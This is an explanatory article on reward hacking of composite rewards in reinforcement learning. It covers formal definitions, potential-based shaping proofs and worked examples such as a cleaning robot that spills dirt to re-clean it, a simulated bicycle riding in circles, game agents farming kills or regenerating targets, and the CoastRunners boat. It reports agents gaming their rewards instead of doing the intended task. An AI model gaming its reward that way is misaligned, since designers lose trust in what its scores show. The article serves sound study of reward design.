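# Reward hacking of composite rewards in multi-objective and hierarchical reinforcement learning

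## Composite rewards and two ways to collect them without doing the task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The reward is a number computed by a rule that the system's designer writes. Often this rule adds up several smaller rewards, called components, such as one for each finished part of the task, each bit of progress towards the goal, or each quality the result should have. The total is a composite reward. Agents sometimes find ways to collect the components without doing what the designer wanted, which is a form of reward hacking. Known cases range from a simulated bicycle in 1998 to software agents that run on language models in 2026.

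### Policies and returns

At each step of learning, the agent is in a state, which for a cleaning robot might consist of its position and a map of the dirty parts of the floor. The agent takes an action, such as driving forward or switching on the brush. The state changes, and the agent receives a reward, which may be zero or negative. The agent chooses its actions by a rule called its policy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, gives the example of a household robot that learns to put away a mug. The robot earns positive rewards for actions that bring it closer to that goal and negative rewards for breaking the mug.

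Training changes the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of all the rewards in one run. Most designers discount later rewards, which gives

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps late keeps about 37 per cent of its value; with γ = 0.9 it keeps practically nothing. Chance usually plays a part in a run, so the figure that counts for a policy is its expected return, the average over many runs. The purpose behind the reward does not enter the calculation. If an odd policy has a higher expected return than a sensible one, training favours the odd one.

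### Why designers split a reward

The simplest reward is given once, when the agent completes the task. But an untrained agent acts more or less at random, so it almost never completes a long task and has nothing to learn from. NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, is an extreme case. The player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but according to Dharna and colleagues, wins are so rare that rewarding them alone gives a learning agent no usable signal. Researchers therefore commonly train NetHack agents on the game score, which also counts kills, gold and descents to deeper levels.

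The same shortage of feedback occurs at a far smaller scale. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a cleaning robot on a five-by-five grid with only four dirty squares. Random exploration still gave the robot too little to learn from, so Osei added a reward for moving closer to the next dirty square or to the bin.

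Designers also split a reward because one quality is seldom enough. A vacuum cleaner, for example, should pick up dirt, save electricity and make little noise. The simulated vacuum cleaner in *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) has three objectives: avoiding collisions, cleaning and recharging. If it neglects recharging, its battery runs down and the run ends early. In *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel (2026) note that rewards in robot control often combine terms for progress on the task, accuracy in following a target pose or speed, and control effort. Developers of language models do much the same when they reward both correctness and brevity.

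In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) suggested that a combination of rewards may be harder to hack than a single one. They left open how to combine them, such as by taking the average or the minimum, and warned that some bad behaviour might affect all the rewards at once.

In practice the usual choice is a weighted sum:

R = Σ wᵢrᵢ = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Each rᵢ is a component, and each wᵢ is a weight that the designer sets. Because the components are summed, an agent can make up for complete failure on one by doing well on the others, at a rate the weights determine. Taking the minimum instead would prevent this, but it rewards improvement only in the worst component, so it tends to bring back the sparse feedback that led the designer to split the reward.

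Multi-objective reinforcement learning studies agents with several objectives, which may compete. According to Nauman and colleagues, its methods learn policies for many combinations of the objectives, often by giving the policy the objectives' weights as an additional input. A user can then change the balance without training a new agent. Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides decisions between a high-level controller, which chooses a subtask such as reaching a door, and a low-level policy, which carries it out and commonly receives a separate reward for completing it.

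### What counts as reward hacking

To say that an agent hacks its reward, one needs something to compare the reward with. This is the true reward: what the designer wants, written as a reward that the agent does not train on. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, built what they describe as the first formal definition on this comparison. Let J(π) stand for the expected return of a policy π. A paid reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if there are two policies, π and π′, with

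J_paid(π) < J_paid(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the reward the agent collects and lowers the one the designer cares about. The definition does not require π′ to be the best policy under the reward the agent collects. Training often stops before it reaches that policy, and the harm can happen at any point in training.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose that cleaning these rooms is truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, respectively, but the robot receives a reward of 1 for each. It receives 2 for cleaning the attic and bedroom and 1 for cleaning only the kitchen, while the true values are 2.5 and 3, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order. The robot's reward includes every room and counts the clean ones accurately, but its weights are wrong. If the kitchen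 were truly worth 2, the same equal rewards would be unhackable. With time for all three rooms, the robot would clean them all under either reward, so the disagreement matters only if it must choose between rooms or if training stops before it has learned to clean the whole house.

Such disagreements are very hard to rule out. A policy's expected return is the sum, over every state and action, of the reward for taking that action there multiplied by the discounted number of times the policy does so. Two reward functions that differ even slightly will therefore generally disagree about some pair of policies, provided that policies may choose randomly among actions with any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. For a finite set of policies,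 unhackable pairs outside these two cases always exist.

Almost every composite reward is therefore hackable in this strict sense, but Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to lead to hacking. Their definition also includes harmless cases in which an excellent policy earns a low proxy reward. For example, a policy that solves climate change might earn little reward for washing dishes, but they note that an agent is very unlikely to find such a policy while learning to wash dishes. The danger in a particular case depends on how much reward the exploit earns and how easily the agent finds it during training.

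### The cleaning robot that makes messes

Amodei and colleagues observed that a robot rewarded for cleaning messes "may intentionally create work" to get more reward. The idea is older than their paper. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) credit Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence with the example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can collect more. The textbook's example measured success by the amount of dirt cleaned up in an eight-hour shift, without requiring the dirt to be new.

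Suppose the office floor has one mess on it. At each step of a 100-step run, the robot can clean, spill or wait. It earns 1 whenever it cleans up a mess and 0 otherwise. The designer wants a clean floor, so let the true reward be 1 for each step that ends with the floor clean.

| Policy | Paid return, no discount | Paid return, γ = 0.99 | True return, no discount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait throughout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
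| Clean once, then wait | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Clean, spill, clean, spill … | 50 | 31.9 | 50 |

The robot that cleans and stops is rewarded once. The robot that keeps spilling and cleaning is rewarded on every odd step, 50 times in all, and leaves the floor dirty half the time. It collects far more reward than the tidy robot but scores lower on the true reward, which is the reversal in the definition. Discounting does not help, because the spilling robot's return is 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + …, which exceeds 1 for any discount factor γ above zero. Changing the size of the reward per mess does not help either, because it multiplies both returns by the same number. A penalty of 1 per spill would help, because the robot's 50 cleanings and 50 spills would then add up to 0, compared with 1 for the tidy policy. Potential-based shaping, which rewards progress and penalizes lost progress, rests on the same idea.

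In the first two rows, a robot that begins by waiting and learns to clean improves by both measures, from 0 to 1 in paid return and from 0 to 100 in true return. Only the next improvement in paid return lowers the true return. Skalse and colleagues point to published experiments with this pattern, in which both rewards rise together until the true one suddenly collapses while the paid one keeps rising, so a designer who watches only the paid return sees steady progress.

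The textbook advises rewarding the robot for a clean floor instead. *Russell Norvig Chapter 02*, a reader's notes on the relevant chapter, gives the general rule that one should design the measure around what one actually wants to achieve in the environment. The robot then gains nothing by spilling, but it needs some way to tell whether the floor is clean. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot rewarded for seeing no messes could just close its eyes.

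Osei measured a variant of this in a grid where the sensor counts the squares that do not look dirty, and the robot can either carry dirt to a bin or put a rug over it. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. The one that hid the dirt reached a final sensor count of 24.0 and disposed of nothing, while the one that used the bin reached 23.9 and delivered 3.6 of the four units of dirt on average. A network that Osei then trained on the sensor signal alone also ended with no deliveries. The network's result comes from a single layout in a small preprint, and the reported numbers are slightly inconsistent, since a final count of 23 implies that three squares had stopped looking dirty but the paper counts two. The comparison of the handwritten policies does not depend on the network's result.

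Hiding dirt is reward hacking that exploits a bad sensor, and it would work just as well if the reward had only one component. Composite rewards can fail even when every component measures something real.

### Repeating a component and skipping the hard one

The spilling robot collects one component of the reward repeatedly by undoing its work and doing it again. This takes a sequence of steps, since the robot must get back to a state in which that component is available. It works only if the whole loop leaves a net gain, in which case the loop is called a reward cycle.

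The environment can also do the undoing. In the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small simulated battles, the designers rewarded teams of agents for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The shields of the Protoss, one of the game's races, regenerate over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents passed up chances to finish off Protoss units, let the shields recover and then shot them down again. This is a recollection without figures, but the mechanism is plain enough, since agents can't earn more reward for damaging a unit's shields once it is dead.

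An agent can also ignore the hard component of its reward and collect only the easy ones. A single decision is enough, and nothing has to be undone or repeated. Suppose the cleaning robot faces a dried stain and earns 1 if it removes the stain and 1 if it makes no noise. Scrubbing is noisy and works three times in ten, so its expected reward is 0.3. Standing still always earns 1, so the robot does best by leaving the stain.

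*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of failure in a model with one decision and two reward components. One action always earns the easy component, while the other can earn the hard component but sometimes fails to. If the rule for combining the components treats them alike, an idealised version of training, with the randomness averaged out, ends at the easy action even when the starting policy favours the hard one.

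Changing the weights could not stop the spilling robot, but it does help here. The robot will scrub if the weight on cleaning is more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times the weight on quiet, but the right ratio is hard to know in advance. A robot that has barely begun to learn may remove only one stain in fifty, so the ratio would have to exceed 50. If the designer sets it that high and the robot later becomes skilled, the robot will give up quiet altogether for any gain of more than two percentage points in its chance of success. A weight high enough to get the hard component learned may therefore leave the easy one with almost no influence.

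Both kinds of exploit can occur in the same agent. Dharna and colleagues report that in the 2021 NetHack Challenge, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels of the dungeon, where they killed monsters repeatedly and made no progress towards the amulet. New monsters kept appearing, so the agents could keep earning points for kills without attempting the descent, where the hard part of the game lies. Limiting the points for kills would have stopped the repetition, but it would not have made the lower levels easier to survive.

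## A simulated bicycle paid for approaching its goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a distant goal and rewarded it for getting closer, but the agent rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified which rewards for progress leave the optimal policy unchanged. Their method, potential-based shaping, is still in use.

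### Balance first, then a destination

Randløv and Alstrøm call the ride a composite problem because the agent has to keep the bicycle upright and steer it to a particular place at the same time. The agent learned to balance, as Randløv (1998) describes in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*, an article for a Danish magazine. At each step it received the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose how hard to turn the handlebars and how far to shift its weight sideways. Its only feedback was a punishment when the bicycle fell over. In its first 151 attempts, the agent never got further than 7 metres. Across 40 agents, it took an average of about 500 falls before an agent could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

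One punishment was enough because an untrained rider falls in every attempt and so gets feedback quickly. But the goal in the 1998 experiment lay 1,000 metres away, according to Weyrer, Manzl and colleagues (2024) in *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning*, and a bicycle that wanders at random will hardly ever reach it. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal. This is called reward shaping, in which the designer adds rewards to guide the agent early in learning. Weyrer and colleagues note that later algorithms have reached the goal without shaping, so shaping made up for a weakness in the methods of the time.

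The first version of the reward included a bonus for approaching the goal but no penalty for riding away. The agent circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, behaviour that Randløv and Alstrøm wrote "was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

### What a lap earns

Suppose the agent earns a reward of 1 for every metre it moves closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. A bicycle riding in a circle of radius r spends half of each lap approaching the goal and half retreating. It gets 2r metres closer as it travels from the far side of the circle to the near side, so it earns 2r per lap and loses none of it on the way back.

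| | Radius 20 m | Radius 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one lap | 126 m | 314 m |
| Reward for the approaching half | 40 | 100 |
| Charge for the retreating half | 0 | 0 |
| Laps needed to earn as much as a straight ride to the goal | 25 | 10 |
| Distance ridden by then | 3,142 m | 3,142 m |

The reward per metre does not depend on the size of the circle. Each lap is 2πr metres long and earns 2r, or 1/π (about 0.32) per metre. A straight ride earns 1 per metre but ends after 1,000 metres. Without discounting, a bicycle that circles for more than about 3.1 kilometres therefore earns more than one that goes to the goal. An extra reward for arriving only increases the distance the bicycle must circle to earn more.

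Discounting changes the comparison, since the straight ride earns its reward sooner. Circling earns more only if a reward keeps at least 68 per cent of its value over the time it takes to ride 1,000 metres. An agent that corrects its balance many times a second needs thousands of steps to cover that distance, and with γ = 0.99 a reward loses more than 99 per cent of its value over 500 steps. Such an agent would earn more by riding straight, even under the flawed reward, so circling may not have been the best policy. It only had to earn more than the agent's earlier behaviour, and an agent that has barely learned to balance may find it easier to hold a steady turn than to steer towards a distant point.

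Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, another set of lecture slides, attributes the circles to a bonus for balancing that outweighs the reward for arriving. That would be a different failure, in which the agent neglects the harder component because it can collect the balancing bonus anywhere, including on a straight road in the wrong direction. Randløv and Alstrøm themselves write about riding towards the goal, so their account should be preferred.

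The other standard example is a soccer robot, which Ng and colleagues discuss alongside the bicycle. The robot's real task is to score, but goals are rare, so its designers also rewarded it for getting to the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrates" next to the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score. If each touch earns 1 and takes two steps, the robot earns 500 in a run of 1,000 steps, so a goal would have to be worth hundreds of touches to make scoring the better strategy. The story includes no measurements, but the behavior requires only a reward for contact and no penalty for losing it.

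### Charging for retreat

Klassen's slides simplify the bicycle example to four positions in a row before the goal. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the last one into the goal, which gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each forward step before the last. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives −1, so going forward and back again gives a total of 1. With no discount and no time limit, the agent can always get more reward by making another round trip before entering the goal, because the 100 will still be available afterwards.

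The designer can fix this by numbering the four positions 0, 3, 6 and 9 and adding the change in this number to the agent's reward. A step forward still gives a reward of 2, but a step back now gives −4. Going forward and back therefore gives −2, as it did before the designer added anything.

Ng and colleagues state this in general form. The designer chooses a potential Φ, which assigns a number to every state. When the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′, it receives, on top of its ordinary reward R,

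F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The theorem is that adding F never changes which policies are optimal, whatever potential the designer picks and however the environment behaves.

The proof takes one line of algebra. In a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T, the discounted sum of the extra rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third takes away, and so on. Sums that collapse in this way are called telescoping sums, and all that remains of this one is

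γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the first term shrinks to zero. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The agent does not choose that state, so shaping changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The policies therefore keep their order, and the shaped and unshaped rewards form an unhackable pair.

Klassen gives the proof in another form, in terms of single decisions. The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action there and then follows its policy. Shaping changes Q(s, a) to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). This subtracts the same amount for every action in a state, so the action with the highest Q-value stays the same.

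For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a bicycle riding a lap of radius 50 metres then earns 100 while approaching the goal and loses 100 while moving away. For the soccer robot, the potential could be 1 while it has the ball and 0 otherwise, so the robot loses the reward for each touch when it lets the ball go.

A potential can reflect finished subtasks as well as distance. Ng and colleagues tested one on a grid where the agent has to pick up four flags in a fixed order before going to the goal. The agent gets a reward of −1 per step, and the potential is minus a rough estimate of the steps remaining. The estimate assumes that the five legs are equally long and that the agent is always halfway through the current one. If the whole trip should take about 50 steps, the potential is −45 at the start, −35 after the first flag and −5 after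 the last.

Without discounting, the proof needs two more conditions, which Klassen lists. The environment must have a final state that the agent never leaves and where it receives no further reward, and every policy must eventually reach that state. Otherwise the returns being compared might be infinite.

### Why other bonuses are unsafe somewhere

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse. For every bonus F that does not come from a potential, one can construct an environment and a true reward for which F changes the best policy. Such a bonus may therefore lead to worse policies unless the designer knows something more about the environment, but the result does not imply that it does harm in every environment.

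If F does not come from a potential, there are two endless routes from the same state with different discounted sums of F. Suppose the sums are 5 on route A and 2 on route B. We can then build an environment where the agent's only decision is which route to take, and the true reward is 0 on A and 1 on B. The agent should take B, but with the bonus it gets 5 on A and 3 on B, so it takes A. A potential-based bonus could not cause this, because its discounted sum is −Φ(s₀) on both routes.

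A reward cycle provides such a pair of routes. Route A goes round the cycle forever, and route B goes to the goal. Without discounting, A's bonus grows with every lap, so it eventually exceeds any fixed reward at the end of B. Parr explains the converse, that without discounting, a bonus is safe if it adds up to zero around every loop. The potential Φ(s) can then be defined as the total bonus along any route from a chosen reference state to s. All such routes give the same total, because if two differed, the agent could complete each with the same route back, and at least one of the resulting loops would not add up to zero.

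*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) shows that all this has a close counterpart in physics. Carrying a weight up a hill and down again takes no net energy against gravity, whatever the path, because gravity is a conservative force, meaning that it is the gradient, or steepness, of a potential. The paper defines a discounted gradient, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), and proves that a bonus has the same total on all endless routes from a given start exactly when it is the gradient of a bounded potential.

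The analogy also gives a local test, which compares the total discounted bonuses of two two-step routes that share a start state and an end state. The difference corresponds to the curl in vector calculus, and it is always zero if the bonus comes from a potential. The approach bonus fails the test. For a robot that can stand still, a step towards the goal and back earns 1, while waiting for two steps earns nothing, although both routes end where they began. In environments where any two first steps from a state can lead to a common state one step later, a bonus that passes the test everywhere must come from a potential.

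Jenner and colleagues use this framework to strengthen the converse. The original proof assumes that the designer knows nothing about the environment, so the agent might be able to jump from any state to any other. Real designers know more. Someone who builds a grid for a robot, for example, knows that the robot can't teleport across the grid, even if they are unsure where the walls are. But this extra knowledge gives the designer no additional freedom. Potential-based shaping is still the only bonus that is always safe, provided that whenever two different states can follow a given state, it is possible that different actions lead to them.

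Complete knowledge of an environment lets a designer use reward changes that would be unsafe elsewhere. On a railway that only runs towards the goal, a bonus for approaching it needs no penalty for retreat. The bicycle needed that penalty because it could ride in circles. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies in one given task, and this set is larger than potential-based shaping.

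### The discount factor and the end of a run

The discount factor in γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) looks like a detail, and Parr mentions that people sometimes leave it out. Paying Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead is harmless when the agent does not discount. When it does, the sum no longer collapses completely. Each Φ(sₜ) enters once with the factor γᵗ⁻¹, when the agent arrives in sₜ, and leaves with the factor γᵗ, when it moves on. Over an endless run this gives

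−Φ(s₀) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s₁) + γΦ(s₂) + γ²Φ(s₃) + …]

The agent now in effect receives (1 − γ)Φ for every step it spends in a state, so it has a reason to stay where the potential is high, usually near the goal. It gains Φ when it enters a state and loses Φ when it leaves, and because it discounts future rewards, leaving later makes the loss smaller. The correct formula removes this advantage by giving an agent that stays in place γΦ − Φ, a penalty of (1 − γ)Φ per step. With γ = 0.99, the missing penalty is only one per cent of the potential per step, but its discounted sum over an endless stay equals the full potential.

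A related problem arises when a run stops after T steps, because the term γᵀΦ(s_T) does not vanish and depends on where the agent stopped. Marek Grześ pointed this out in 2017, according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025). His remedy is to set the potential of every final state to zero, so that the last step subtracts the potential the agent had built up. This includes the state in which a run ends because time is up.

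A robot one step from its goal shows how the two rules work together. Its current state has a potential of 10, and γ is 0.9. The robot can finish now, which ends the run, or wait forever. The table gives the discounted sum of the shaping rewards for each choice, excluding the true reward for reaching the goal.

| Shaping reward | Potential of the goal | Wait for ever | Finish now | Which choice shaping favours |
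|---|---|---|---|---|
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | −10 | −10 | Neither |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0 | 0 | −10 | Waiting, by 10 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 12 | −10 | 0.8 | Finishing, by 10.8 |
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 12 | 0 | 2 | Finishing, by 2 |

The first row is the only one in which the true reward determines what the robot does. In the second row, the robot will stand in front of the goal forever unless reaching it is worth more than 10.

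A run can usually end without reaching the goal, so shaping that pushes the bicycle towards finishing can favour the worse rider. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, the true reward is 100 for arriving, and the potential is the metres of progress made, without discounting. A reckless rider always crashes after 900 metres. A careful one arrives half the time and otherwise falls after 100 metres. If the potential stays in place at the end of a run, the reckless rider earns 900, while the careful one averages 600, the mean of 1,100 and 100. If the potential is zero in every final state, shaping adds nothing to either total, so the careful rider averages 50 and the reckless one earns 0.

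### A bad reward stays bad

The theorem relates the shaped reward to the designer's original reward. If the original reward ranks policies wrongly, shaping preserves the mistake.

The robot that earns 1 for each mess it cleans up spills dirt so that it can clean it up again. Suppose its designer adds a potential that is 1 when the floor is clean and 0 when it is dirty. Without discounting, the robot now earns 2 for cleaning and loses 1 for spilling, so each round of spilling and cleaning still earns it 1. The potential's contributions cancel over the round, leaving only the original reward for cleaning.

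To break this cycle, the designer has to replace the reward for cleaning, and a potential alone can't do that. If the potential were the robot's entire reward and were set to zero in final states, every policy would have the same return and the robot would have no reason to prefer one over another. The robot also needs a reward for what the designer wants, such as 1 for each step with a clean floor, which the potential can then make easier to learn from. The flat penalty for each spill gives the tidy robot a higher return, but the difference is only the value of the clean floor at the end of the run, which is the term that Grześ's rule removes. A designer may keep that term, but it is then part of the objective.

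### Shaping as a choice of starting values

Potential-based shaping has no influence on which policy is best. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) showed that, for a large family of learning methods, it instead changes what the agent expects before it has any experience.

Q-learning, the method in Wiewiora's proof, keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After each step, it compares the old estimate with the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. The difference is the error, and the method corrects the old estimate by a fraction α of it:

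Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Wiewiora compares two learners that go through the same sequence of steps. The first receives shaping rewards and starts from some table of values Q₀. The second receives no shaping rewards but starts from Q₀ + Φ. On the first step, the first learner's error contains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) because its reward does. The second learner's error contains the same two terms because its discounted estimate for the next state includes γΦ(s′) and the estimate it subtracts includes Φ(s). The errors are equal, so both tables change by the same amount, and by induction this is true of every later step.

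The two tables therefore always differ by exactly Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions depend only on differences between Q-values, and under any such rule the two learners behave identically. One example is the ε-greedy rule, which takes the action with the highest value except for a small share of random moves. Wiewiora concludes that a designer who works with a table can leave out shaping and initialize the table with the potential instead.

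This explains why shaping is safe, since learning eventually overwrites the starting values, and why it may do little good. Wiewiora cites earlier work by Koenig and Simmons on agents that have to find a goal. If the starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. With optimistic starting values in a deterministic environment, it grows only polynomially. A poorly chosen potential can have the same effect as starting values that are too low. The theorem doesn't prevent this slow learning, because it concerns only which policy is best.

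Müller and Kudenko show how sensitive learning can be to the starting Q-values. They used an ideal potential, the return that an optimal agent would get from each state. With this potential, the shaped reward is exactly zero for every optimal action and negative for every other, so the agent only has to find the actions with zero reward. They tested it on a 25 by 25 grid with the start and goal in opposite corners. When all Q-values started at 1 or at −1, the agent had still not settled on a good policy after 100,000 steps. When they started at zero, it learned fast but took a long time to become stable. Starting them 0.01 away from zero removed that delay.

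This happens because, when all the values start at Q_init, an estimate rises after its first correction only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q_init. With γ = 0.95 and a starting value of 1, the threshold is 0.05. Even an optimal action has a shaped reward of zero, so its estimate falls and the agent moves on to the next action, and it has to try them all many times. With a starting value of −1, the threshold is −0.05. Forty steps from the goal, a step in the wrong direction has a shaped reward of about −0.01, which is above the threshold, so its estimate rises and the agent repeats it.

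Fine-grained potentials cause another problem, which Grześ and Kudenko described in 2009. Suppose the bicycle moves 3 centimetres per step, γ is 0.99 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. At 1,000 metres, the shaping reward is 10.03 for a step towards the goal and 9.97 for a step away from it. Both look like large rewards to an agent whose values start at zero. If the potential is instead the progress made so far in metres, even a step straight towards the goal has a negative shaping reward after the first 3 metres. The sum over an endless run is still the same for every policy, but the agent learns from one step at a time.

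Müller and Kudenko's remedy is to shift the potential by a constant. Adding b/(γ − 1) to the potential of every state except the final ones changes each shaping reward by exactly b, apart from the reward for entering a final state. If every ordinary step has the same reward r, the right choice is

b = (1 − γ)Q_init − r

which cancels the effect of both the starting values and the step reward. With Q_init = 1, γ = 0.95 and r = 0, b comes to 0.05 and the shift to −1. That is what Wiewiora's result would lead one to expect, since a potential of −1 undoes a starting value of 1. For fine-grained potentials they make the potential grow exponentially, so that even small improvements earn a reward with the right sign.

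In their main test, the agent again crossed a grid, with γ = 0.95 and a reward of 1 at the goal. They combined starting values of −1, 0 and 1 with several shifts. For each starting value, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps. The potential was a perfect guide to the goal, and they trained five agents per setting, so the experiment shows how much a mismatch can hurt but provides little evidence of how much shaping helps when the designer's knowledge is incomplete.

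Two standard control problems are closer to practice because a neural network replaces the table and the designer can't simply set the starting values. In Mountain Car, the agent must drive a weak car out of a valley by swinging back and forth. The reward is −1 per step, so the formula suggests a b of about 1. Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down whenever it turns round. Over ten training runs per setting, the agent solved the task reliably only with b = 0 and b = 1, and b = 1 gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, the agent balances a pole on a cart and receives a reward of 1 per step. Any b of zero or less made learning faster and more reliable than without shaping, while with b above zero the agent hardly learned at all.

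The shift caused a problem when Müller and Kudenko gave the agent on the grid −1 for every step instead of a reward at the goal. With starting values of zero, b is then 1 and the shift is −20. Final states must keep a potential of zero, so the agent earns a shaping reward of about 20 for entering one, including whatever state it is in when time runs out. Some agents found the goal quickly. Others kept returning to an ordinary square where an earlier run had timed out, and did not reach the optimal policy within the training budget. With unlimited training, random exploration would eventually have taken them to the goal often enough to correct the mistake.

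## A racing boat paid for targets that reappear

CoastRunners is a boat-racing computer game. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe an agent that learned to collect these points without finishing the race.

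### The boat in the lagoon

OpenAI included CoastRunners in an internal benchmark for racing games, assuming that a player's score would reflect how well the player raced. The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear after a boat knocks them over. There it turned in a large circle, timed to hit each target just as the target reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its score was on average 20 per cent higher than human players' scores, and higher than a boat can score by completing the course normally.

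The boat's circles resemble those of the simulated bicycle, but the bicycle had to lose progress before it could earn its reward again, and its designers did not penalize that loss. The boat doesn't have to undo anything, because the game itself puts the targets back. A designer could subtract a target's points when it reappears, so that circling earned nothing. But a boat that hit the target once and sailed on towards the finish would lose those points too.

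Later accounts sometimes describe the reward differently from OpenAI. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) write in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the agent was rewarded both for collecting items and for winning the race. OpenAI mentions points only for targets and states that the game does not directly reward progress around the course. The difference affects the remedy, because one could try increasing the reward for winning only if the score included one.

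OpenAI suggested three ways to avoid such problems besides designing rewards more carefully. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the race. People could rate its behaviour during training, and even a very small amount of this feedback might have stopped the circling. Or the agent could infer from many similar games that finishing is usually the point. Clark and Amodei warned that, with this last approach, an agent used to games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat leaving the road as minor even where it is dangerous.

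### Eight tiles and four arrows

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) recreates the problem on a small grid as one of its test environments. The boat moves around a ring of eight tiles with a wall in the middle. The four corner tiles are plain, and each of the four tiles between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. The boat gets a reward of 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow, and a reward of −1 on every step. A run lasts 100 steps, and rewards are not discounted.

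The true reward is the boat's winding number, which is its total clockwise motion minus its total counter-clockwise motion. The table compares two ways the boat can behave during a run that starts in a corner.

| Behaviour | Reward per round | Steps per round | Return over 100 steps | Laps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sail clockwise | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 8 | 50 | 12.5 |
| Step onto one arrow tile and back | 3 − 2 = 1 | 2 | 50 | 0 |

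The two boats receive the same reward at every step (2, −1, 2, −1 and so on), so their returns are equal with or without discounting. The tie becomes reward hacking in the strict sense once the boat sailing laps makes any mistake. If it wastes two steps bumping into the wall, it enters 49 arrow tiles instead of 50 and earns 47, which is less than the boat that steps back and forth earns, even though it completes more than twelve laps.

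Leike and colleagues trained agents with two learning methods, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, using 20 random seeds and dropping the worst quarter of the runs. With both methods, the agents learned to collect a high reward by stepping back and forth on the spot. One likely reason is that this requires the right action on only two tiles, while a lap requires it on all eight. Leike and colleagues do not blame the learning methods, since the reward gives an agent no reason to prefer sailing laps to stepping back and forth.

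They point out that the reward does not have the form of potential-based shaping. A penalty of 3 for leaving an arrow tile against the arrow would be enough to stop the boat from repeatedly stepping on and off the tile, because each round would then lose 2 while a lap still earned 4. But if the whole reward for moving came from a potential that depends only on the boat's position, a full lap would earn no more than standing still. The intended behaviour on a race track is itself a reward cycle, so the designer has to keep that cycle rewarding while removing the others.

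### Paying for each target once

The boat in the lagoon never reverses, so a penalty for going backwards would not affect it. The obvious remedy is to give the points for each target only the first time the boat hits it in a run. The boat could then earn points for the three targets in its circle only once, and would have to leave the lagoon to earn more.

On the grid, the original reward depends only on the boat's position and action. If each tile gives its reward only once, the same move onto the same tile earns 3 on the first visit and 0 on the second, so calculating the reward also requires a record of what the boat has already done.

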